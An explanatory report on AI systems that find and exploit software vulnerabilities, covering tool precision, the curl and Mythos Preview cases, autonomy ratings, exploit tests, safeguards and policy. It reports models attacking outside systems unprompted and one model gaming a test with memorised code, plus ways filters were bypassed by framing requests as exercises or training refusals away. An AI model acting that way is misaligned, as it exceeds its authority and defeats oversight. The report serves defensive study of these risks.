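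The second part measured precision on 24 actively maintained projects and modules, including parts of the Linux kernel. Li and colleagues examined 6,442 warnings and classed 5,896 of them, or 92 per cent, as false. The noisiest tools dominate that total, so it is a poor guide to any one tool. Claude Code had better recall than Codex on the known flaws but worse precision here, with 103 of its 131 warnings false, compared with 9 of Codex's 44. Claude Code was cheaper per warning, at $1.77 against $2.93, but dividing each agent's total cost by its true warnings gives about $8.30 per real flaw for Claude Code and $3.70 for Codex.

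Codex made most of these verdicts, labelling the warnings from every tool, including its own. People rechecked 621 of the labels and agreed with 94 per cent of them. They checked up to ten warnings per tool from each repository, which would cover most of Codex's 44 warnings, so its good result probably doesn't come from grading itself leniently.

In 3,734 of the false alarms (63 per cent), the tool misjudged what a piece of code does, for instance by mistaking an ordinary variable for newly reserved memory. In another 861, it did not follow the program far enough. Claude Code, for example, reported that a Linux kernel function failed to release some memory when it stopped early, but the function that had called it released the memory. In 543 cases the tool overlooked a safeguard or a clean-up step. One model combined two versions of a function in the text editor Vim, each written for a different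 operating system, and described a sequence of events that could not occur in any working copy.

Traditional tools also raised false alarms. CodeQL issued 6,345 warnings on a single multimedia project, 4,827 of them for a missing check that the project's conventions made unnecessary.

### Claude Mythos Preview and other results on real software

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations that build or maintain widely used software, about 50 of them by May, so that they could repair their code before other companies developed models with similar skills. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

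In the first month the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. That total is hard for outsiders to assess, because the partners counted the flaws themselves and most of the details were still secret. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers', though the update gives no rate. Mozilla's developers found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of the Firefox browser while testing the model. This result is firmer, since developers have little reason to fix code that isn't broken.

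Anthropic's best-known accuracy figure comes from its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan produced 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of these serious candidates and judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real.

The table sets this beside three other published results.

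| System | Share found real | Reports judged | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 90.6% | 1,752 candidates that the model had rated high or critical | Six security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases |
| XBOW, June 2025 | 72% | 886 closed reports | The bounty programmes that received them |
| RepoAudit, May 2025 | 94% | 185 reported bugs | The projects' developers |
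| DeepSeek V4 Pro with the DeepSec harness, October 2026 | 94.5% | About 106 reports over two runs | Other models, plus working demonstrations |

Each percentage measures something different. Mythos Preview's figure covers only whether a flaw exists, and it excludes the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low. The assessors agreed that 1,094 of the 1,752 (62.4 per cent) were high or critical. Nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated. Anthropic projected from these rates that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The projection holds only if the candidates that the firms examined resemble those they hadn't reached, and Anthropic doesn't explain in the update how it chose the ones they examined.

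XBOW, a company whose agent tests websites, sent the agent's findings to companies through HackerOne, a platform that handles bounty reports. Lbath and colleagues record 1,060 reports. The companies had judged 886 of them and found 72 per cent of those to be genuine. The other 174 were still open, so the final share could be anywhere from 60 to 77 per cent. XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before sending them, so the share of genuine flaws in the agent's raw output was probably lower.

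RepoAudit's 94 per cent is the share of reported bugs that developers confirmed or fixed. Li and colleagues sampled the warnings that the tool produced and classed about 93 per cent as false. The two figures can both be correct because they measure different things. They also come from different projects, and just two projects accounted for 451 of RepoAudit's 489 warnings in the later study. Someone who wants to use the tool on other code can't predict its precision from either figure.

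DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, had the best precision in Galea Curmi and Wilde's comparison but one of the lower yields. It found about 50 flaws per run, or 19 per cent of the 265 that all the models together found. GLM-5.3 found 121 per run with a precision of 85 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro found fewer partly because it reviewed its own work so strictly, and 66 of the 100 reports it dropped later proved true. A finding counted as confirmed only if it passed a review by a model from a different family and the flaw was successfully demonstrated on a test copy. This is stronger evidence than a model's opinion, but the program's maintainers did not judge the findings, and Galea Curmi and Wilde accept that maintainers might regard some of the flaws as tolerable.

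### The experience of maintainers

Maintainers are often the best judges of whether a report is right, because they know what their program is supposed to do. They also spend unpaid hours reading reports that turn out to be wrong. The best-documented case is curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that runs in practically every phone, car and games console.

In May 2025, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote that the project had not seen a single valid security report made with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025). He began to ban people who submitted what he called AI slop and compared the flood of reports to an attack on the project. His talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* described reports of vulnerabilities in functions that did not exist. Many were long and elaborate, and somebody had to check every claim. According to Lbath and colleagues, about 5 per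 cent of curl's reports in 2025 were confirmed. The project closed its bounty programme in January 2026.

In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) reports on a February talk in which Stenberg described the low-quality reports but also said that tools built on language models sometimes found flaws that other tools had missed. By April, according to posts that Willison (2026) collected, Stenberg was receiving fewer low-quality reports and a great many ordinary security reports, "many of them really good", which took him hours every day. Most of the flaws were minor, and the project had last published a high-severity one in October 2023.

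In May 2026 curl's security team received a report from a Mythos Preview scan. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the report listed five vulnerabilities that the AI itself had labelled "confirmed". After some hours of work, the team agreed that one was a vulnerability. Three others were limitations that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability. The team rated the vulnerability low in severity and, as heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports, planned to fix it in a release at the end of June.

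One out of five is far below 90.6 per cent, and chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few findings. If each finding had independently had a 90.6 per cent chance of being real, a result this poor would occur less than once in 2,000 scans. Findings from one program aren't really independent, though, since a model that misunderstands how curl is meant to behave will probably make the same mistake several times. Different standards of judgement may also help explain the gap. Security firms assessing the open-source scan reproduced each problem, but a documented limitation can also be reproducible, and a maintainer who has told users about it will still call the report false.

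Stenberg did change his mind about AI reports in general. In an October 2026 post arguing that the project cannot simply ignore vulnerability reports, he wrote that the slop had practically disappeared since the spring. Better models and more careful users are the obvious explanation. Ending the bounty may also have helped, because people could no longer hope to be paid for guesses. The timing makes it impossible to separate the two causes.

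The encryption library wolfSSL, which billions of devices use, is at the other end of the range. Lbath and colleagues write that 97 per cent of the flaws reported there were confirmed. They took the figure from a company post about an Anthropic security initiative and do not give the number of reports behind it. At least one of the library's flaws was serious. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found that an attacker could forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and built a working exploit to demonstrate it. That would have let a criminal run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The flaw, CVE-2026-5194, now has a patch.

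How a report was produced predicts its quality at least as well as which program it concerns, so the figures of 5 per cent for curl and 97 per cent for wolfSSL do not show that AI tools fail on curl and work on wolfSSL. The curl figure covers everything that strangers submitted to a bounty programme in 2025, often with a chatbot and no testing. The wolfSSL figure comes after more than a year of further progress and apparently from organised scanning.

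### From announced findings to CVE records

Public CVE records include only a small part of the tens of thousands of findings that have been announced. Anthropic's scan of open-source software started from 6,202 serious candidate flaws. By late May 2026, the company estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers. They had patched 75, and 65 of those had public advisories, which usually carry a CVE number.

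Some of the missing findings were never real, as happened with curl, or turned out to be minor. But most of the gap at that date came from slow human work and deliberate secrecy. Anthropic or a security firm had to reproduce each candidate, check whether a fix already existed and write a report. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for disclosure, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Once a maintainer has a report, coordinated disclosure normally keeps the details private for up to 90 days. (For maintainers who wanted findings sooner, Anthropic sent 1,129 bugs without checking them first, and these are a different product from the assessed ones.)

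Many repaired flaws will never have a CVE record. Maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without publishing an advisory, and a company that fixes its own internal systems has no customers who need a CVE number. Lbath and colleagues counted 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026 that name an AI system as the finder, under 3 per cent of the total. They treat this as a minimum because most records name no tool. Counting CVE records therefore can't confirm or refute a company's announced total. Named patches and advisories are better evidence because an outsider can inspect each one.

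### A common scale for the published claims

Lbath and colleagues, three of whom work at the US standards institute NIST, tried to make such claims comparable. In a survey that covers work up to November 2026, they rate four tasks separately: discovering a flaw, validating it, patching it and validating the patch. For each task they record how much a system did alone, how often the results were correct and how good the evidence is. Their autonomy scale follows the one engineers use for self-driving cars and defines each level by the work left to a person.

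| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing in the task |
| A1 | Advise a person, who performs every action |
| A2 | Carry out specific steps that a person sets |
| A3 | Plan and run the whole task, while a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Complete the task on a given target with no human help |
| A5 | Choose its own targets and work on many of them over long periods |

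A person who checks the results afterwards doesn't lower the level, since that check is how anyone learns whether the results are correct.

Correctness on this scale means precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. At C0, most are not real, and the autonomy level doesn't count. At C1, most are real, though each is still worth checking. At C2, precision matches an expert's, or is about 90% if no expert rate has been published. C3 is expert precision on code that specialists and fuzzers had already examined for years. The evidence grade is E1 if the only support is the builder's own report, E2 if the report has details others can check, such as named targets or advisories, and E3 if an independent party has confirmed the result. A C3 rating requires at least E2.

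For their survey, Lbath and colleagues gathered 53,057 sources and used AI agents to pick out those that reported relevant results. The agents read in full the 1,100 sources most likely to affect the ratings. They had to support every rating with a quotation, and a script confirmed that 99.6 per cent of these quotations appeared word for word in the source. Two sets of agents scored each combination of task and type of access. Two of the human authors then reviewed all 128 steps in the resulting timeline, 85 of which rest on direct evidence from real software.

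In an early test, the two authors scored 16 combinations themselves and agreed with the agents' autonomy level on only 10. They then wrote down the rules they had been applying and had the agents rescore everything, which raised agreement to 15. The improvement is real, but some of it was to be expected because the agents were now following the authors' own rules and the authors were looking at the agents' answers. The agents also ran on Anthropic's Claude models, while some of the most important evidence concerned another Claude model. The human review and the published list of sources reduce the risk of bias from this overlap but don't remove it.

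The survey concludes that agents can now discover and validate vulnerabilities in real software without human help (A4) and at expert precision (C2). This holds for the best restricted, public and open-weight systems. Only Mythos Preview reached C3, based on the outside firms' assessments. Patching had reached expert correctness only in systems available to selected partners, and the evidence on validating patches was the weakest and came mostly from the builders. Agents that chose their own targets had reached C1. When Lbath and colleagues excluded results supported only by a builder's claims, they lost XBOW's result, which moved the date when agents first worked without help from June to August 2025 but didn't change the conclusion about discovery today.

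Each rating describes the best result anyone has shown, so an ordinary product may perform far worse. The border between C1 and C2 is also a judgement, and Mythos Preview's 90.6 per cent is barely above the threshold of about 90. The model's report on curl, the kind of long-examined code that C3 refers to, was mostly wrong. One scan of one program doesn't overturn an assessment of 1,752 findings across many projects, but it does show that the reports one maintainer receives can be much less accurate than the average.

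### Questions to put to an accuracy claim

An official or maintainer who is offered such a system can learn a good deal by asking how its makers arrived at their percentage.

- Does the figure cover everything the system flagged, or only the reports left after filtering? If people did the filtering, the buyer will need people to do it too.
- How many reports did somebody judge, in how many programs, and who selected them? A percentage without a count could rest on a handful of cases.
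- Who decided that each flaw was real? A maintainer, a hired security firm and a second AI model may reach different verdicts on the same report, and some of them may have an interest in the answer.
- How many of the flaws were still serious after a person had reviewed them?
- Were the flaws public before the model's developers finished training it?
- Does the quoted cost include checking? Galea Curmi and Wilde put DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost at 50 cents per confirmed flaw, but that leaves out the independent review and the demonstrations that did the confirming.

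Nobody can fully measure a tool's recall on real software, because that would require a complete list of the software's flaws. Lbath and colleagues therefore based their correctness scale on precision.

Researchers can pool the findings of many systems and measure the share each one found, as Galea Curmi and Wilde did. This overstates every system's share, because the pool omits flaws that all of them missed. Their pool held 776 findings, of which 265 were security flaws and 511 were ordinary bugs. Further checks and experiments on the same code then confirmed another 65.

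Running one system twice doesn't solve the problem either. GLM-5.3 found 127 flaws in its first run and 115 in its second, with 82 in common. If the runs were independent, the second run's recall would be about 65 per cent, the share of the first run's flaws that it also found (82 of 127), and the program would contain about 178 flaws. But the pool already contained 265, so the second run's recall was at most 43 per cent. Two runs of the same model tend to miss the same flaws, so their overlap makes the search look more complete than it was.

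A buyer can at least measure recall on a chosen set of flaws. An organisation that has fixed vulnerabilities in its own software without publishing them can run the system on the old code and count how many it finds. The result applies only to flaws like those, which people or earlier tools had already found.

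## Judging how much the tools help attackers

An AI system that finds real flaws helps whoever runs it. Someone who learns that the booking program doesn't check whether a booking belongs to the user requesting it can report the flaw to the maker or use it to collect guest lists, and finding the flaw takes the same work either way. A working demonstration of the flaw saves a maintainer from wasting hours on a false alarm, but it is also most of what an intruder needs.

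Lbath and colleagues treat patching as mainly defensive and rate the other three tasks as useful to both sides. An attacker has little reason to repair someone else's program. Checking patches, one of the other three tasks, is presumably useful to attackers because a fix that fails leaves a way in. Even a good patch helps attackers once it is public, because it shows them where the flaw was and many machines won't have it installed yet.

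Arguments about AI and hacking often mix up four questions: what models can do in tests, who can obtain them, what attackers do with them, and whether defenders gain more than attackers. These questions need separate answers, because a model may be able to build attacks that no criminal has tried, and attacks can become more common while software as a whole becomes safer.

### What models have achieved in tests

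Turning a flaw into a reliable exploit has always slowed attackers down. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*, Claude Mythos Preview made this step much easier, building working exploits for every major operating system and web browser. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in the Anthropic study *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability is one of the main reasons the company restricted the model.

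The most quoted result concerns the Firefox browser. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay by Schneier and David Lie, reports that Mythos Preview turned a set of flaws it had found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model produced two. The essay doesn't give the number of attempts, so the comparison shows a large improvement between models but not a success rate.

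Two later studies give success rates for flaws that the software's maker had fixed but whose fix hadn't yet reached many users. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take scarce skills. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the relevant fix, and of 25 such flaws that the security company Mandiant studied in 2020, 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit.

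*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on 18 recent Firefox fixes. Mythos Preview produced a crash that proved the flaw for 14 of them and a working exploit for 8. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the fix for the flaw used in the first exploit 18 days before releasing it to users. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, built two exploits.

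The same researchers then tested models on 21 flaws that Microsoft had fixed in the core of Windows, using compiled programs without the source code. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the flaws and built 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, and no other model built one. Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of those 14.

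These tests were easier than a real attack in some respects. The Firefox tests ran one component separately from the full browser, so the exploits did not have to get past the browser's other protections. The Windows flaws help only someone who can already run a program on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also told the models which changes were security fixes. They point out that a real attacker has to choose victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

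In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, an independent research group, tested GLM-5.3 against the full Firefox browser. The model comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, and anyone can download it. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). In each case, an attacker could have read files on a person's computer if that person just opened a web page. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest success took 12 hours.

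An ordinary criminal starting from scratch could not have repeated this for $1,000, because the team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment. Success against the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed, so a repeat should be harder. GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome browser after similar spending, though Ament and colleagues think a stronger open-weight model or better instructions might succeed.

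A browser exploit gets an attacker into one machine, and tests on simulated networks measure how much further a model can go by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11 and then stalled. A run cost about $46. AISI's simulated networks have no one watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so progress there overstates what the same model could do against a well-guarded organisation.

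The testing company Irregular later tried GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular also tested whether the model could find flaws planted in open-source code. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that the researchers examined, the model had drawn on code memorised from training. This makes the test less informative about zero-days, because a model can find a planted flaw by comparing the altered code with the original it memorised, but it has no clean version to compare when the flaw has always been there.

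Models under test at several AI companies have also attacked outside systems without anyone directing them to.

### How soon others can obtain such models

Developers run closed models on their own computers, where they can watch for misuse and cut users off, but anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model privately. The time that open-weight models take to match closed ones is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare. Several groups have measured this lag, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Epoch AI. Epoch AI's figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

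| Who measured | What they compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 with the best US models | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two open-weight models on short hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on a combined index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Scores on twelve security benchmarks since 2024 | About 8 months |
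| Lbath and colleagues | First documented unaided discovery of flaws in real software | 10 to 14 months |

The figures differ partly because they cover different periods. AISI measured a delay of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so an average that goes back to 2024 will be longer than a measurement of this year's models. The delay in the last row is long because it uses the date of the first published result on real software, and people may have been able to obtain one well before then. Lbath and colleagues treat it as an upper limit.

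Anthropic made the most direct comparison, between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and its own restricted model, Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that both models can build complete exploits without help. In 410 attempts on flaws in browser engines, GLM-5.3 succeeded 12 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 14 per cent. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the counts as 50 and 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four months after Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview.

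Open-weight models seem to match the best closed ones sooner at finding flaws than at exploiting them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. The two scored almost the same on CyberGym, the benchmark of known flaws. On a benchmark of exploit building, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

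Not every attacker needs the newest model. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, according to Schneier. Aisle sells a competing product, but other evidence also suggests that more people can now find flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 different people or organisations credited in CVE records during the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70 per cent of the credits went to first-time finders. The records omit newcomers who found flaws but didn't report them.

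### What attackers are known to have done

In May 2026 Google announced that it had, for the first time, identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds that the attacker planned to use the exploit widely and that Google may have prevented this. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the criminals were targeting a popular administration tool, but their own errors probably hindered them, and the tool's maker has since issued a patch. Google inferred the use of AI from features of the code that a more careful group could have removed.

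One case doesn't show how common such attacks are. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, identified 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 that people had found with AI help. Of these, 14, or 1.3 per cent, were known to have been used in attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* notes that the rate for all vulnerabilities in the period was about the same. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* cautions that the largest bug-hunting programmes began only in April and May.

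Garrity's figure is reassuring about one worry, that publishing thousands of AI-found flaws would hand them to criminals, but it is weak evidence on whether criminals use AI. The 14 would not include a flaw that a human researcher found and a gang used a model to exploit. It would also leave out a zero-day that a gang found with AI and kept quiet about, since nobody would know to credit an AI tool.

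Lbath and colleagues looked at how quickly flaws enter a catalogue kept by CISA, the US civilian cyber agency. The catalogue lists flaws that CISA has reliable evidence attackers have used. For flaws listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time from record to listing was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24 and 30 per cent of each year's entries were listed on or before the day of the record, with no trend over the period. The 2026 figures cover records published up to mid-July.

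VulnCheck's figures seem to contradict this, because its median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But VulnCheck included flaws that attackers first used long after publication, which pull the median up, while Lbath and colleagues left out anything listed after 90 days. Attackers may therefore be exploiting older flaws sooner without exploiting new ones any faster. VulnCheck's other figures fit this explanation. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, much as before, and the share attacked by the day of publication fell slightly, from 28.9 to 23.4 per cent.

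Some of the acceleration that people attribute to AI also predates the tools. Mandiant found that in 2018 and 2019 the first known attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after its patch. By 2023 the average was down to 5 days, and language models were not yet finding flaws in real software.

The warnings since September are more alarming. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. AI-found flaws were also more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted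 hacks* (2026) describes attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

The steady figures and the warnings can both be right, if only because they cover different months. VulnCheck's data end in June and the catalogue analysis ends in mid-July, while Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. The British agency says the rise began in September, which is consistent with better open-weight models having contributed, although the timing alone can't prove it.

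The two kinds of source also measure different things. Suppose criminals regularly use 100 known flaws and each flaw leads to ten break-ins a month. If AI lets them try five times as many targets, break-ins rise from 1,000 to 5,000 a month, but CISA's catalogue would still list 100 flaws and the time from disclosure to listing would not change. The British agency described a similar pattern. It considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

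Each source has limitations. A catalogue of exploited flaws omits undetected attacks and attacks that use stolen passwords instead of a flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that its count of zero-day attacks in 2025 may be incomplete. Google also sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in customers worrying about attacks. The government warnings draw on victims' reports and on intelligence that outsiders can't inspect, and investigators often can't tell whether an intruder used AI.

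A lack of reported attacks is especially hard to interpret for open-weight models. Blanco relays an argument by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. That counts somewhat against predictions of immediate disaster. But when someone runs the model on a private machine, its developer has no log of the use, so even a serious attack might never be traced to the model.

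### Safeguards and their limits

Restricting a model's release gives selected defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues argue that Project Glasswing let Anthropic's partners find flaws in critical software before malicious actors had a comparable model. By Anthropic's own comparison with GLM-5.3, that head start lasted about four months. Z.ai chose a much shorter one, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

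Schneier and Lie accept that it makes sense to let the largest vendors patch first, but object to a single company deciding whose systems get defended first. They add that Mythos Preview probably performs worst on software unlike its training data, such as that in medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. An attacker with expertise in one of those fields could make up for the model's weakness there, but few of the specialists who might do the same for defenders were among Anthropic's partners.

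As a further safeguard, OpenAI and Anthropic use identity checks, requiring organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether this reduces misuse. The illicit resale of model access suggests that some attackers get around account controls, but also that the controls are inconvenient enough for people to pay someone else to evade them.

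Dual use creates a difficulty for misuse filters, the systems that block suspicious requests, because a defender and an attacker may ask for exactly the same thing. Ament and colleagues presented their Firefox work to the model as a security exercise and otherwise behaved like attackers, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but never got past those on Claude models. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own, but the GLM-5.3 result agrees with the experience of Epoch AI and Irregular. CAISI had also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with exploit development.

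People who download a model's weights can avoid even a good filter. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, but that critics doubt such protections still work once a model is downloaded. Those doubts are well founded, because screening and monitoring happen on the developer's computers and a private copy runs without them. Refusals are part of the model itself, but AISI explains that someone with the weights can often train them away easily. The developer can't recall copies that have already been downloaded.

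Developers can also try to keep hacking skills out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. That doubled its failure rate, but the score was still far above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

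The modest effect is not surprising, because a model that understands code well enough to repair it can work out a good deal about attacking it, even without attack manuals in its training data. The advantage of this method is that every copy of the model has the same gap in its knowledge. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that people who download open-weight models can train them further for specific tasks, so a determined user might still fill the gap.

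Stricter controls also hinder some defenders, because a volunteer maintainer or a small hospital is less likely than Microsoft to be on a company's list of trusted partners. Z.ai argued for broad access on these grounds when it launched GLM-5.3, and it published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had identified in 269 open-source projects. OpenAI loosened its own limits somewhat in June 2026 by making its specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber model more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

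Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting the best models delays the spread of their abilities by only a few months, and that defenders should assume attackers have those abilities. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to install fixes, but it is worth much less if they only find flaws and nobody repairs them.

### Who gains more

The argument that the tools favor defenders is that a software company has its program's source code and can scan it before anyone else sees it. The company can then remove a flaw for every customer with one change, and an attacker who finds the same flaw benefits only until that change arrives. If companies make such scans a normal part of writing software, attackers will have fewer mistakes to find. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google Cloud's security business,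 expects code to eventually become harder to exploit than ever, after a dangerous period.

Public records give this argument some support. CVE records that makers issued for their own software rose 2.8 times between the first ten months of 2025 and the same period in 2026. Those from outside researchers and bounty programmes rose 1.6 times, although they had been growing faster since 2022. Lbath and colleagues infer that owners of code have gained the most from AI discovery so far. Garrity also thinks the best models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before the makers do. However, both conclusions rest on disclosed flaws. The records can be used to compare owners with outside researchers, but not with attackers, who don't file CVE records.

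The argument that the tools help attackers rests on the machines that don't get the fix. Xiao and colleagues single out industrial control systems, medical devices and other equipment that owners can update only at fixed times or with a vendor's help. Ordinary organisations are slow too. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding by Verizon that organisations had fully dealt with only 26 per cent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. On this view, a successful defensive scan can do harm for a while, because attackers can turn a published fix into an exploit in hours. Defenders have to test and install every fix, since an attacker needs only one that somebody missed.

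AI may also help attackers with tasks other than finding flaws. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most criminals back. A privately run agent could help them break in, stay hidden and move through a victim's network, so one person could supervise several intrusions at once. If he is right, counting vulnerabilities misses much of the change, and restricting the few models that are best at building exploits would leave much of it unaddressed. The British agency's account of cheap models, familiar methods and more persistent attacks fits Saxe's argument better than one centred on brilliant new exploits.

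The two cases mostly apply to different software. Owners gain where they scan their own code and updates install themselves quickly, while attackers gain where a fix becomes public long before people install it, which now includes some well-run software. Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox because its automatic updates make it close to the best case for defenders, yet GLM-5.3 broke into all six versions tested. Mozilla was updating Firefox about once a week by then, and Ament and colleagues warn that even this may be too slow. A hospital that updates its medical scanners twice a year leaves attackers far more time, and it may well be less safe than before even if the average program is getting safer.

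## Government testing of models before release

A head start of a few months helps defenders only if they know that a more capable model is coming. A government that tests a model before its release can learn how well it attacks software, warn hospitals and power network operators, and give software makers time to patch. Officials have to measure this ability and decide what level calls for special treatment. In the United States, an intelligence agency now leads this work, mostly in secret, while Britain's testing institute publishes results.

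### From test results to a threshold

British and American testers jointly evaluated Kimi K3, for example, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They gave it 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and recorded how far it got towards a working exploit for each (CAISI, 2026). They also ran it on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network.

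Kimi K3 never reached the last stage of exploit building, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

Kimi K3 would escape scrutiny if a government examined only models that can build complete exploits, but not if it examined all models that can take over the simulated network unaided. Chance could also affect which models are selected, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

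CAISI usually combines several benchmarks into a single score, on which an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model scoring 400 points higher solves it about 91 per cent of the time. On an easier task that the first model solves 91 per cent of the time, the same 400 points raise the rate only to 99 per cent. A threshold set as a success rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks the testers picked. The combined score reduces that problem, but Kimi K3's score was based only on the Chrome flaws, so it was less certain than other models' scores.

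Test conditions can also hide a model's ability. A model may look harmless only because a filter makes it refuse to attack, so the testers switched off the outer safeguards of the US models they used for comparison. A poor harness has a similar effect. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, got much better results with Naptime's tools.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of the order concerns defence. Section 2 directs agencies to strengthen military and civilian government networks, hire more security specialists and set up a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The testing provisions are in section 3.

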